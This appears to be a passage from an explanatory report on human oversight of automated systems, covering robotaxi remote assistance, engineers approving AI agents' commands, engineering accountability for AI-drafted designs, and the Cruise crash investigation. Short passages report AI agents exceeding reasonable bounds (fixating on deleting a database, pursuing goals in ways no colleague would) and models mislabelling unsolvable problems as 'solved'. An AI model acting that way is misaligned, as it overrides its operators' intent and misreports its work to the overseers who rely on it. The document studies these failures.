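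Insurers can avoid this problem by comparing whole groups of cars. In a 2024 study that the NTSB summarises, the IIHS compared Nissan Rogues (model years 2017 to 2019) and BMWs (2013 to 2017) that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After adjusting for differences such as headlight quality, it found no lower crash rate in the cars with partial automation. The IIHS concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience. Emergency braking does reduce crashes, and buyers can get it without automated steering.

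That is the best evidence here on overall safety, but it doesn't show that partial automation causes crashes. Owners use the automation for only some of their driving, so a modest benefit or harm might not show up in the total. The cars are also older than BlueCruise, the hands-free system Ford introduced in 2021, so the results may not apply to hands-free systems.

Inattention appears to be common, but most lapses are harmless because no car is stopped in the lane ahead. In an IIHS survey of people who owned cars with partial automation from three manufacturers, owners said they were more likely to do other things while using it, and thought this was safer than doing them while driving manually. Between 12 and 52 percent, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. In a separate study of a system that required hands on the wheel, drivers triggered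 a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

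## Can one person oversee a fleet of vehicles or a stream of AI actions?

A driver using BlueCruise has one car to watch. Companies that run driverless taxis have far fewer remote staff on duty than cars. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). Engineers who run several AI agents at once are in a similar position, because one agent may need approval while the engineer is busy with another. These arrangements work only if each car or agent seldom needs a person, and they fail if many need one at the same time.

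### Remote driving and remote advice

In *remote driving*, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a video link. In *remote assistance*, the person only gives information or advice, such as whether a road is closed or how to get round a parked lorry, while the car's software keeps driving and decides whether to follow the advice.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies which of these they use. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff cannot drive them remotely, and May Mobility and Zoox gave similar answers. Tesla lets staff take control remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo said it had never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but had not used it outside training.

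Delay is a serious problem for remote driving, because the driver sees the road as it was a moment ago and each command takes time to reach the car. If the picture and the command each take 250 milliseconds to arrive, a car going 30 mph covers 6.7 metres in that half second, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts. At 10 mph it covers 2.2 metres during the same delay, which is one reason to keep remote driving slow. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established a comparable limit for remote advice.

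The senator's office criticises Waymo for using assistants in the Philippines, where the typical one-way delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for those in the US. That difference matters little for advice, since an assistant takes seconds to read and answer a question. The greater danger is that the scene changes during those seconds, so the car has to check the advice against what its sensors now detect. Waymo's letter to the senator describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

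This safeguard works only when the car has good evidence of its own. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin had requested help with something its software could not determine confidently, so it had little basis for rejecting the assistant's wrong answer. The NTSB says the assistant was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain the mistake.

A limited view affects both kinds of remote work. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes in which Tesla's software got stuck and a remote driver took over. In one, the car hit a metal fence at 8 mph, and in another it hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In the third, in Houston in May 2026, the car hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph and nobody was hurt, which supports Tesla's case for a low speed limit. Crash reports only cover crashes, so Electrek's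 remark that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision doesn't show how often interventions go wrong. Tesla does not publish the number of interventions, so nobody outside the company can work out that rate.

Waymo's assistants answer requests and do not watch particular cars, which spares them the long quiet periods that wear down attention. But they cannot catch silent failures, because those never lead to a request.

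### How many people a fleet needs

The average number of busy assistants is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the time each one takes, in hours. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars and each sends a request every two hours, for a total of 500 requests an hour. If each request takes one minute, about eight assistants are busy on average (500 / 60 ≈ 8.3).

The company needs a few more than eight assistants, because requests bunch up by chance. If requests arrive independently and vary in how long they take, a standard formula from queueing theory gives an average wait of about 70 seconds per car with nine assistants and about three seconds with twelve. A shared pool therefore needs few spare people on an ordinary day.

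Now suppose something makes every car send a request every ten minutes. The company needs 100 assistants but has twelve. Requests arrive at 100 a minute and the staff answer twelve a minute, so the queue at first grows by 88 cars a minute. It stops growing only because waiting cars send no further requests. By then, each car gets an answer about every 83 minutes and spends about 73 of those minutes waiting, so about 880 of the 1,000 cars are standing still at any moment.

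The calculation for ordinary days assumed that cars make requests independently of one another. That assumption easily fails when the cars run the same software on the same streets, just as such cars tend to make the same errors.

It is hard to judge how close any real fleet is to its limit because all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff intervene. Waymo said in its letter that its cars resolve most requests themselves before an assistant answers, and that the rate per mile has fallen, but it withheld the rate itself as a trade secret.

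The published figures set only a loose upper limit on how often the cars request help. Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour an assistant was on duty. If each answer took a minute, assistants working without pause could handle at most one request every 5.7 miles, or about one per mile if each answer took ten seconds. The real rate could be far below both limits, so the ratio of staff to cars is a poor measure of how much the cars depend on people.

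### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars.

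In a filing with California's public utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported no notable trouble at unlit traffic signals during the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests from its cars rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. If each had sent one request at the same moment, 70 assistants taking a minute per answer would have needed about 12 minutes to answer them all, even if they served no other city. A car crossing the area could also reach another dark traffic light a few streets later and send a second request.

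Waymo's records show 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in those 11 hours. In over 96 percent of them, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the problem at dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, later wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted each stop as a different car.

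The city described the effect on emergency services in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026). A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times. They spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes.

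Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA. The hotline the city relied on to get stuck cars moved therefore failed at the same time as the system the cars used to get help. An earlier warning came in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response.

The backlog does not explain all of the disruption that day. Firefighters had to move a Waymo car at the burning substation soon after 2:18 p.m., well before requests surged. SFMTA also acknowledges that city records are not enough to cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Emergency calls were about 40 percent above average that day, and most were unrelated to driverless cars.

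Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Better management could have suspended the service sooner. But the cars were also programmed to wait at the junction for an answer, which was safe only if answers came quickly. According to Aurora's letter, its trucks must instead carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if no assistant responds for any reason. Waymo's cars can also pull over when they lose their connection, but the company attributes the December delays to the number of requests.

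Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. The company therefore needs fewer people in an emergency and does not have to keep enough staff for the worst day of the year. But one human decision now applies to hundreds of cars, so any mistake in it affects all of them.

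The cars will also get fewer human checks when they cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, which suggests they usually cope. But an assistant confirmed some of those crossings, so the total does not show how well the cars would do alone.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's Chinmay Jain said at a March 2026 hearing that the company could add assistants as demand rises. Waymo would not tell the supervisors its ratio of remote staff to cars or when its capacity would grow. Without this information, the city cannot judge whether the extra assistants would be available within minutes, as a surge of this kind requires.

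### Approving an agent's actions

The same arithmetic applies to an engineer supervising software agents. Suppose each agent proposes a command every two minutes and the engineer needs 30 seconds to understand one. The engineer can keep up with four agents, but with twelve has only ten seconds for each command.

Overload is much harder to see in an engineer approving an AI's commands than it was among Waymo's assistants in San Francisco. When the assistants fell behind, cars stood in the road and people complained. An engineer who falls behind can clear the queue by approving commands without reading them, which speeds up the work. The company sees more finished tasks and learns that commands went unchecked only when something breaks.

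Anthropic's data on its programming agent showed that users approve requests more freely as they gain experience. A high approval rate alone does not prove that they are careless. If 99 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, almost the same rate as someone who approves everything. To tell the two apart, a company would have to check how they handle the harmful requests, for example by inserting a few harmful commands in a safe test environment.

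Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, told The Register that people who must repeatedly approve AI agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). Brandwine compares them to hospital staff who jump at every alarm on their first day and stop responding after enough false ones.

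This is an experienced engineer's judgement, and the quoted remarks contain no measurements, but the research on complacency gives it some support. Hembree also points out that Amazon sells services for running agents, and that customers can run many more agents if a person does not have to approve each step.

### Why review falls behind

A company can start another agent in minutes for the cost of some computing time, but hiring and training another experienced reviewer takes months. Reviewing is also slow, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the reasons for each part of a change, which its author already knows, and then think about what the change might break elsewhere. Roda writes in *When nobody checks the work* that incidents over the past year have shown AI tools generating or applying changes faster than people can check or fully understand them.

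The way companies measure work can widen the gap. In an October 2026 memo to Amazon's software engineers, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), senior engineers acknowledge that some teams have tracked AI use, code changes and the number of reviews. They call these measures deeply flawed and warn against using them as targets, although they have found that the measures correlate well with results so far. A target for completed reviews would be especially risky, because reviewers could meet it fastest by reading less.

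The memo tells engineers to judge work by its long-term outcomes. That is a better standard, but according to the memo, these outcomes can arrive late and be hard to measure. A reviewer who misses a fault today may get no feedback for months.

Some companies no longer rely on a person to approve every step. Amazon gives each agent its own identity, so its logs record that an agent acted, and for which engineer. It also restricts what each agent may do and adds automated checks. The engineer remains responsible for the result. If an agent writes a script that causes an outage, Brandwine says, "that's still my responsibility". Anthropic likewise made an automated check the default for its programming agent on most plans. Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, describes a similar move in cybersecurity, from people approving actions to AI doing the work under general human oversight.

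These changes shorten the queue by reducing the number of decisions a person must make. They also let more actions go ahead before anybody has looked at them, so the company depends more on the automatic limits. Naming a responsible engineer does not stop a bad command at 3 a.m., though it may make that engineer more careful about the permissions the agent gets.

In Brandwine's example, an agent asked to upgrade a database may fixate on deleting and recreating it. Amazon got much better results by explaining in the agent's instructions why this would cause an outage than by just forbidding it. The explanation can steer the agent towards a safer method, but the agent may still ignore it, whereas permissions that exclude deletion work even when the agent ignores its instructions.

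### When agents respond to the outage

Two large outages in November 2026 renewed concern about changes to software that people depend on. Roda notes that nobody has linked either outage to AI.

On November 12, Microsoft's online office services failed for about a day. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden defect in Windows that made certain servers unresponsive under heavy load. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from another service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. The servers would normally have handled these conditions. Microsoft has said that AI agents were not involved.

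The next day, US aviation authorities stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours after instability spread across 17 of the country's 22 en route control centres, as Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, traced the failure to two incompatible types of router. Moving one circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse, and messages flooded the system. Three days earlier, the authorities had expanded an AI planning system called SMART nationwide, but officials did not link it to the failure.

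Some engineers would like agents to deal with such incidents first. Boris Tane, who founded a company based on the idea, proposes that agents investigate alarms, fix what they can and call a person only when they are stuck. This would spare engineers many night-time alarms. As in remote assistance for cars, the machine would determine when a person is called.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects AI agents to fix many incidents but worries about the ones they cannot fix. An agent may not recognise that it is stuck and keep trying repairs that make things worse. To repair anything, it needs permission to change live systems without waiting for a person, and Hochstein doubts that people can predict what it will do with that permission. He cites an OpenAI talk about security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In those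 incidents, agents pursued their goals in ways no reasonable colleague would.

Hochstein's scenario is a forecast, and a good agent might instead shorten most outages. But the scenario does show when people would have the hardest job. They would join late, when the fault was already too complex for the agents, and would have to work out both what had originally failed and what the agents had changed. The agents might still be making changes while people investigated.

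## Can an engineer take responsibility for work produced by AI?

Amazon's engineers answer for what their AI agents do because the company has decided they should. For bridges, buildings and water systems in the US, state licensing laws put this responsibility on an individual licensed professional engineer, who signs the plans and stamps them with a personal *seal*. The seal certifies that the engineer did the work or directed it. The engineer then answers for it to the client, the licensing board and possibly a court.

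### What the seal requires

*Responsible charge* is the legal term for the control that engineers must have over work they seal. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) cites a model licensing law that defines it as direct control and personal supervision. NSPE reads this to mean that the engineer takes part "from conception to completion" and either makes the engineering decisions or has authority over the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in the design is not enough.

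This rule makes sense because a finished drawing records what the designer chose, but not what the designer assumed or overlooked. A reviewer can check that a 400 mm deep roof beam will carry the stated load, but the drawing won't show that the designer forgot about snow drifting against the taller building next door. Someone who helped choose the loads would have been more likely to think of it.

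AI makes the rule harder to follow. It can produce a set of plans in minutes, so the engineer may not see the design until it is finished.

### The report and the plans in Case 24-2

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2), an opinion from NSPE's ethics board, concerns "Engineer A," an environmental engineer who had relied on a mentor to check drafts. After the mentor retired, a client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant, along with plans for changing the groundwater infrastructure at a site Engineer A knew well. Engineer A used AI for both, although the AI drafting software was new to the market and Engineer A had never used it.

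Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching the web for copied phrases. The client found it satisfactory, apart from minor edits, but said it read as if two people had written it. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review and adjusted a few things to suit the site. The client found misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lacked safety features that local regulations required.

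The board reached three conclusions:

1. Using AI for the report was partly ethical, because Engineer A was competent in the subject and verified the text. It was partly unethical, because Engineer A had put the client's private information into the AI software without permission and had left out required technical citations.
2. Using AI to draft the plans was not unethical in itself. Failing to keep responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the work was unethical.
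3. Engineer A had no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client about the AI, unless the contract required it.

The board's finding on disclosure fits poorly with its discussion. There, the board wrote that AI "fundamentally shaped" both documents and that this warranted disclosure under the rule on giving credit. Yet its conclusion only advises engineers to consider disclosing AI use when it plays a significant role. An engineer who says nothing therefore complies with the conclusion, but not obviously with the reasoning behind it.

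The board's approval of how Engineer A checked the report also seems to conflict with the rule against reviewing finished work. The board answers that Engineer A treated the AI's text like a draft from an intern. It expects an engineer to set guidelines and constraints for the AI, as they would for an intern, and then to question the result until they understand it. On this view, an engineer who directs the AI has taken part in the work.

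The comparison with an intern works well for a summary of published facts, because the engineer can look up each one. It works less well for plans, where the worst error may be an omission. Engineer A could notice a missing safety feature only by knowing independently that it should be there.

### What other professional bodies say

The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) says that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. The statement gives no procedure for checking AI's work.

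The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors decided that its existing rules were adequate for AI. Under its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024), engineers may use AI as a tool but must review its output for completeness and accuracy, and they should not use it on projects in which they lack competence. A good model therefore does not make up for never having designed a dam. NSPE's ethics board took the same view of an earlier technology in Case 98-3, about an engineer who bought a design CD-ROM advertised with the words "never designed a highway before? No problem."

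In Canada, the Ontario Society of Professional Engineers, which represents engineers but does not license them, gives an example of how an ordinary review can fail (Longo, Shannon and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) 101*). In the example, a trainee asks a chatbot to adapt a standard specification to a project, and a senior engineer checks the project-specific sections and approves it. The chatbot has also changed a standard passage that should never change, which leads to a costly correction. Checking only the project-specific sections would have been sensible if a person had edited the document, since people seldom rewrite paragraphs they have no reason to touch.

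The British guidance is the most practical. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* tells engineers to treat a language model as an inexperienced junior who is overconfident and unlikely to ask for help. A qualified person must still check the work. For the stricter categories of check on British roads and bridges, designers must record which model they used, and checkers should not use any tool based on the same one. Two products with different names may run on the same model and so miss the same errors.

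All these bodies leave responsibility with the engineer, so they differ mainly in how much help they give with the checking.

### A slab with half its reinforcement

Engineers trusted unchecked computer output long before they had language models. *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) describes a case from CROSS, a confidential British scheme for reporting structural and fire safety problems. In a large house, an upstairs block wall did not line up with the walls below, so a concrete slab had to carry it. The designers modelled the blockwork as a thin concrete wall.

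Building Engineer's *Cross Report* explains that when the designers then exported the slab to a second program, the wall became a line with the same stiffness, and this line acted as a concrete beam as deep as the wall was high. In simple beam theory, stiffness grows with the cube of depth, so a beam 2.4 metres deep is 512 times as stiff as one of the same width that is 0.3 metres deep. With this imaginary beam holding up the slab, the program greatly underestimated how far the slab would sag and how much steel it needed.

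The builders put in about half the necessary reinforcement, according to Building Engineer, or less than half, according to Livesey. Cracks in the wall revealed the error. Workers propped up the slab and later installed a heavy steel beam beneath it.

The program may have calculated everything correctly, because the mistake was in the description of the building. Livesey lists four missing safeguards: a check of the modelling concept and results, a basic hand calculation, an independent review of the model, and a look at the final drawings by an experienced engineer. A hand calculation that treated the wall as dead weight would probably have exposed the error in a few lines. The comments published with the report call it "disturbing" that nobody in the office or on site thought the slab looked odd.

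Engineers learn to notice what looks odd by doing routine design work. Longo and colleagues worry that AI will take over this work from junior engineers, who would later be fully accountable by law for designs they lack the skill to judge.

### AI can now do much of the mathematics

IStructE's guidance, which includes a ChatGPT answer from June 2025, says that language models cannot reliably perform calculations and tells engineers to leave that part to people. That claim is out of date for the best models. Pure calculation errors were already rare in the three models analysed in *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025), a test of engineering design. More common failures included gaps in engineering knowledge and textbook solutions that did not suit the task.

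In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models on mechanics problems. The 25 harder problems combined effects that textbook shortcuts treat separately, such as elastic bending followed by yielding in a beam. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 in each of three runs, without tools.

The researchers also wrote 30 pairs of problems in which one version was valid and the other physically impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on ground that can push it up but not pull it down. The loads must lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version includes a gauge reading that shows the end moving down by 2.84 mm, so the right response to that version is "cannot solve".

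GPT-6-Astra and two other models rejected all 30 impossible problems. Three other recent models together failed to reject 12 of their 90. In 11 of those 12, the model pointed out the contradiction, solved a corrected version and still labelled the original "solved". An engineer who read the whole answer would see the warning, but a program that collected only the label and the numbers would miss it. Eight of the 12 cases involved the same type of beam, so the failure rate might be quite different for other problems.

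Results for Anthropic's Opus 5 also changed sharply from one day to the next. It rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 about a day later with the same prompts. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model had changed or its results normally varied that much. When they let it answer "flawed" and name the defect, it rejected all 30. However, allowing that answer made three of the four models they retested solve fewer valid problems.

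Firms could have a second AI check the first, but this can be a much weaker check than a physical calculation. In *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed building structures, and a physics program checked whether each design met the wind and earthquake codes. When a language model did the checking instead, 58 percent of the designs it accepted broke the codes. The study did not use the strongest models available, and better ones might check designs more accurately.

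The physics program was also an incomplete check. With one of the four language models, 91 percent of designs passed it, but only 36 percent also passed separate simulations of earthquakes and wind and a check on whether the proportions were practical to build.

### How a first draft narrows the search

Reviewers of AI work have to find both errors and omissions. An experiment with software developers suggests that seeing the AI's answer makes omissions harder to find.

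Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted faults in small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. In some reviews, the developers started from a list of comments generated by ChatGPT using GPT-4. In those reviews, they kept 89 percent of the comments and mostly looked at the lines ChatGPT had flagged. They found a median of 50 percent of the planted faults, the same as without AI, even though ChatGPT's list already included 42 percent on average. The faults ChatGPT missed included a conversion to base 16 that used base 8.

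If the developers had found half of the remaining 58 percent, the same share they found when working alone, they would have reached about 71 percent. The shortfall suggests that the list replaced some of their own searching, although the remaining faults may have been harder to find, the sample was small and the model is now old. The list also did not save them time. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers finish their own review before they see the AI's.

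Software engineering students described something similar in focus groups for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026). One said that you don't see the problems in a design "because it's just done it for you".

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of this effect for *hazard analysis*, in which engineers list the ways a system could cause harm. Its example is a robot that looks after elderly people at home. An AI's draft might cover collisions and mechanical faults but omit the possibility that someone with dementia won't understand a warning signal. A reviewer who works through the draft may confirm every item and never think about dementia. Siddique calls this narrowing of the reviewer's thinking the competence shadow.

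In the model, four effects each reduce the reviewer's normal ability to find hazards that the AI missed:

| Effect | Why it happens | Share of ability left |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The AI's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to think of | 0.8 |
| Attention | The reviewer spends 70 percent of the effort verifying the AI's list | 0.3 |
| Confidence | The reviewer doubts, and drops, some hazards that the AI did not list | 0.7 |
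| Time | Managers see how fast the AI works and cut the schedule by 40 percent | 0.6 |

Siddique multiplies the four numbers, which leaves the reviewer with about 10 percent of their normal ability. Let *a* be the share of hazards the AI finds, *h* the share an engineer would find alone, and *s* the share of ability left. The expected share that the AI and one reviewer find between them is

*Q* = *a* + (1 − *a*) · *s* · *h*

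If the engineer alone would find 85 percent of hazards and the AI finds 65 percent, then *Q* = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or about 68 percent. That is 17 percentage points worse than the engineer would have done alone, even though everything in the AI's draft may be correct.

Siddique chose these numbers as plausible illustrations, and nobody has measured them in hazard analysis. The result depends heavily on them. With the same AI, a reviewer who kept about two-thirds of their normal ability, instead of a tenth, would do as well as the engineer working alone. A reviewer who kept only a tenth would also do as well if the AI alone found about 84 percent of hazards. (The paper gives this threshold as 74 percent, which does not follow from its own formula.) The numerical argument may therefore become too pessimistic as models improve.

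In the model, it helps to change the order of work so that the engineer writes the first analysis and the AI then looks for gaps. Together they find about 90 percent of hazards. This result follows partly from the model's assumptions, because the formula includes the hazards the AI adds to the analysis but leaves out the possibility that the engineer will be less careful when expecting the AI to catch what they miss.

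Siddique also reports 88 percent for people and AI that work separately and then combine their lists. That figure is for three human analysts, while the 68 percent is for one reviewer. With three people in both arrangements, the formulas give 88 percent for separate work and 73 percent for reviewing the AI's draft. With one person in each, they give 84 and 68 percent. Working separately is still better than starting from the AI's draft, but with a single analyst it falls slightly below the 85 percent that the engineer would find without AI.

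Siddique wants controlled studies in which safety engineers analyse the same system under each arrangement. Such studies would need to follow the engineers over time, since they might learn to resist the effect or become more complacent. The model also leaves out the time reviewers spend on false hazards, which could be considerable. Siddique cites a study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 listed.

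Some developers try to counter the effect with prompts. The hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) is instructed to tell the engineer that it may have missed hazards and to ask for more. This might make engineers more willing to add their own ideas, but by then they have seen the AI's list.

### Is AI just one more tool?

Many people in the industry think AI needs no special treatment. *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), by the research institute of the American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC), draws on interviews with 21 people, including engineers, clients, insurers, lawyers and licensing officials. Several said that AI is no different from the software that engineers already use, and that liability arises when engineers fail to review its output properly. One public client did not mind whether firms use AI, adding, "I care whether the answer is right."

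The institute sorts firms' risks into eight areas: technical reliability, professional liability, data, workforce, ethics and regulation, operations and cybersecurity, finance, and leadership. Very few interviewees saw invented facts as the greatest concern. The institute expects errors to become subtler as AI improves, so reviewers will need to check work that seems sound more carefully. It advises firms to record how they reached their engineering decisions, but not necessarily to log every exchange with an AI. Some clients have begun adding AI rules to their contracts, including duties to disclose its use, so the exception in Case 24-2 may apply more often. The study's 21 interviewees were hand-picked, so it cannot show how common any of these views are.

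The comparison with ordinary software is right about who is responsible, and it has a precedent. NSPE's board decided in Case 90-6 that engineers could seal documents produced with computer-aided design. Ordinary software can be dangerously wrong too, as the slab shows. CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) reports another example, in which the program contained wrong data for a steel section.

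Checks that work for ordinary software can fail for AI. An engineer can run a structural program on a problem with a known answer and reasonably expect the same version to handle that problem the same way next week. Opus 5 was not that consistent even over two days. With structural software, the engineer also decides whether a wall is blockwork or concrete, while an AI may make that choice without reporting it.

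Treating AI as a junior colleague has its own problems. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that reviewers can ask a colleague to explain a change and learn over time what that person does well. A language model's explanation may be invented, and its abilities are uneven. A senior engineer who knows that a trainee is careful with specifications can safely skim some of the trainee's pages, but has no such basis for skimming a chatbot's work.

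NSPE argues that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers, which is more than it asks for ordinary purchased software. NSPE represents licensed engineers, so it has an interest in extending licensing, but its proposal would put some of the duty on people who can change the model.

An engineer can take responsibility for AI-drafted work by making the important decisions and checking the result independently. For the slab, this would mean choosing how to model the wall and estimating the reinforcement by hand before looking at the AI's answer. For the specification, it would mean using software to compare every line with the original. Engineer A could have listed the safety features local regulations required before opening the plans, and would then have seen that some were missing. These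 checks take time, so AI saves much less time than the speed of its first draft suggests. If the schedule leaves no time for them, the engineer should not seal the work.

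## Can the cause of a failure be established afterwards?

Engineers could trace the weak slab in the CROSS case to a wall that a program had turned into a beam, because the error was visible in the computer model. When an AI component fails, the evidence may not exist or may belong to the company under investigation, and investigators may be unable to explain the failure even with a complete record.

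### What an investigator needs

Suppose a hospital tool fails to mark a bleed on a CT scan, a radiologist reports the scan as clear and the patient dies. An investigator needs the image exactly as the tool received it, because other software may have resized or compressed it first. The investigator also needs the tool's output, including its confidence score, since a bleed that scored just below the threshold for marking is a different problem from one that scored near zero. The supplier may have updated the tool since, so the investigator has to know which version was running, as well as which functions were switched on and what threshold the hospital had set. Without a timed record of what the radiologist did, nobody can tell whether the radiologist missed the bleed independently or saw an unmarked scan and stopped looking.

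With all of this, the investigator can run the same version on the same image and confirm that it gives the same wrong answer. This establishes what the model did but not why, because the answer depends on millions of numbers produced by training, and the logs do not contain an explanation of them. The investigator can find out what in the image the answer depended on by altering it a little at a time, perhaps by erasing some printed text, and seeing when the answer changes. Finding out why the model learned to depend on that may require the training data, which the supplier holds. A language model can be asked why it did something, but its explanation may be false.

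### The Cruise collision

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was driving through a San Francisco junction beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing the road ahead against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then drove another 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath.

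Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and published the analysis in a filing with California's public utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). The car's software worked out where an impact had occurred from the positions of nearby objects just beforehand. The car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact.

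The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should still have stayed where it was. But its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot as a stopping place. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. It halted only because the woman's body was resisting its movement and the software detected a mismatch between the wheels. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

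The car moved because the software had the wrong position for the woman and the wrong map label. Exponent found that the failure to recognise her as a person made no difference, because after a collision the software treats anything that is not a vehicle as a pedestrian. Without a record of the software's decisions, an investigator might have recommended better pedestrian recognition and left both errors in place. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so this is another case of a system that caused harm without breaking down.

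The first impact is harder to judge, although the log is just as detailed. Exponent concluded that the car might not have avoided the woman even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The conclusion about the car is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have been enough to avoid her, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did. Cruise blacked out much of the published analysis, and the missing passages may explain the difference.

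Koopman examines an earlier moment, when the woman was walking through the Cruise car's lane. The car more than doubled its speed as she crossed, because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down, or take other care, when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Exponent does list the car's failure to anticipate her return to its lane as a contributing factor. Koopman and Exponent use the same speeds and timings, so their disagreement is about how a competent driver should have behaved, and better data would not resolve it.

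### What regulators first heard

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. The firm found that staff had planned to play officials a 45-second video of the crash and let it "speak for itself". Connection problems probably kept NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging to them. Staff did discuss the dragging that day with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, who saw the whole video.

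Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA, one due within a day and the other submitted on October 11, also left out the dragging. The third included it on November 2, after California had suspended Cruise's permit.

People working for Cruise's contractors had known much sooner. A remote assistant who connected to the car within seconds later recalled being able to "see and hear the bumps". A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. Yet Cruise did not interview its remote assistants until more than a week later.

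In January 2024, the law firm Quinn Emanuel reported that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Companies sometimes admit charges to avoid a trial, but the admission suggests that the firm's finding was generous to Cruise.

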